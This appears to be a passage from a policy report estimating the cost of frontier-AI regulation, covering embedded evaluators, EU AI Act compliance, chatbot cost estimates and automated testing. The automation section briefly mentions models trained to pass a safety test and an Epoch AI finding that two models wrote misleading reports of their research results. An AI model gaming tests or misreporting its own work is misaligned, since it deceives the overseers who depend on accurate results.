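Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access in September. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

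These teams are cheap compared with a regulator. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee a year, Apollo's six people would cost $700,000 for four months, and six evaluators at each of six developers would cost $12.6 million a year. By contrast, American bank supervisors once had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan alone.

It is less clear who will pay in the long run. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which protects its independence but means it must fund its staff some other way. If it relies on donors, philanthropy pays instead of taxpayers, and the work could stop when a donor loses interest. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

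The evaluators also have no power to make a developer act on their findings. A government that wanted to use their work would need its own experts to read the full reports, follow up and issue orders. Two officials for each of six developers would cost about $4.2 million a year, excluding legal costs.

### What compliance costs developers

One of the earliest estimates of the cost of complying with rules for frontier models is The Future Society's 2023 memo. It priced the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which was stricter on these models than the other versions under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, The Future Society estimated the following costs:

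| Item | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | Five staff for three months | €362,500 |
| External evaluation | Ten expert-days at $3,000 each, a flat fee and the developer's staff time | €101,162 |
| Documents and quality management | Based on a Commission estimate for other AI systems | €360,000 |
| **Total** | | **About €824,000** |

The total cost was about 1.3 per cent of the estimated investment in such a model. For a model trained with 100 times as much compute, the cost rose to about €1.4 million, but the share fell to 0.07 per cent because the investment rose to almost €2 billion.

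These percentages are too low. The memo counted the full purchase price of the chips as investment in a single model, although developers can reuse them to train other models. It included staff salaries but not overheads, and left out work that it assumed developers would do anyway. The Future Society was also campaigning for stricter rules and used the result to argue for them. The memo is most useful as a rough guide to the cost in euros. Even five times its estimate would be only about €7 million for the largest model.

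In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that governments underestimate these costs. One of his examples is a reporting rule for advanced models that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected compliance to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the first year's hours. Claude's estimate was 1,140, Grok's 380 and ChatGPT's 280.

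He concludes that the chatbots consistently predicted higher costs than the official sources. But for this rule, ChatGPT's first-year figure was lower than the official one, and Grok's was only slightly higher. The chatbots had no records from real companies, and their answers differed by a factor of four. The official figure is also uncertain, because 5,000 hours split among only five companies would be 1,000 hours each.

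Rinehart's largest totals, up to $210 billion over ten years, come from California privacy rules that could apply to more than 52,000 businesses, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of a law that covers a handful of frontier developers. At the $100 an hour that California assumed for lawyers, even Claude's estimate for the reporting rule would come to only about $115,000 per company.

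Rinehart's criticism of how agencies produce their estimates is better supported. He cites a Government Accountability Office review of 200 estimates, one of which was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Errors this large in both directions are a good reason to distrust any single estimate from an agency or a chatbot.

Reporting rules add relatively little to the government's costs. If officials spent one hour reading for every four hours that companies spent writing, the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 company hours would mean 1,250 hours of work for officials, less than a year's work for one person. The cost rises once officials have to check whether the reports are true.

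### Automating compliance and review

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will make much of this work cheaper. AI systems could run safety tests, look for weaknesses in other models, write reports and watch for incidents. A regulator could use AI to analyse comments on its proposed rules or answer companies' questions almost immediately.

Some costs would remain. AI agents can't guard a data centre, and some tests need people to interact with the model. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model, AI agents can't shorten that wait.

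O'Keefe and Frazier's most original proposal is the "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. They give the example of a law on models that could help a novice to engineer a dangerous pathogen. The law would take effect once the Commerce Secretary decided that an automated test could identify such models for no more than $10,000 per model, with error rates of 1 per cent or less. Small companies could then afford to comply, and developers would have a reason to build the test. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the law might come too late if dangerous models arrived before the test did.

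At that price, testing 200 models would cost only $2 million. But someone has to check the results, because a company could give the test misleading information or train a model to pass it. AI systems are also unreliable judges of their own work, as Epoch AI found when two models wrote misleading reports of their research results. A laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices could show whether the automated test's result for a model was correct, but it costs $1.9 million, as much as running the test on 190 models.

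Evaluators would also find it very hard to show that the test met the 1 per cent standard. They would need to try it on about 300 dangerous models without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that it missed no more than 1 per cent of such models. That is roughly the upper end of Kumar and Manning's forecast for all models above the EU threshold by 2028, and most of those will presumably not be dangerous in this way. The Commerce Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but the law would then rely on a test that might miss far more dangerous models than the 1 per cent standard allows.
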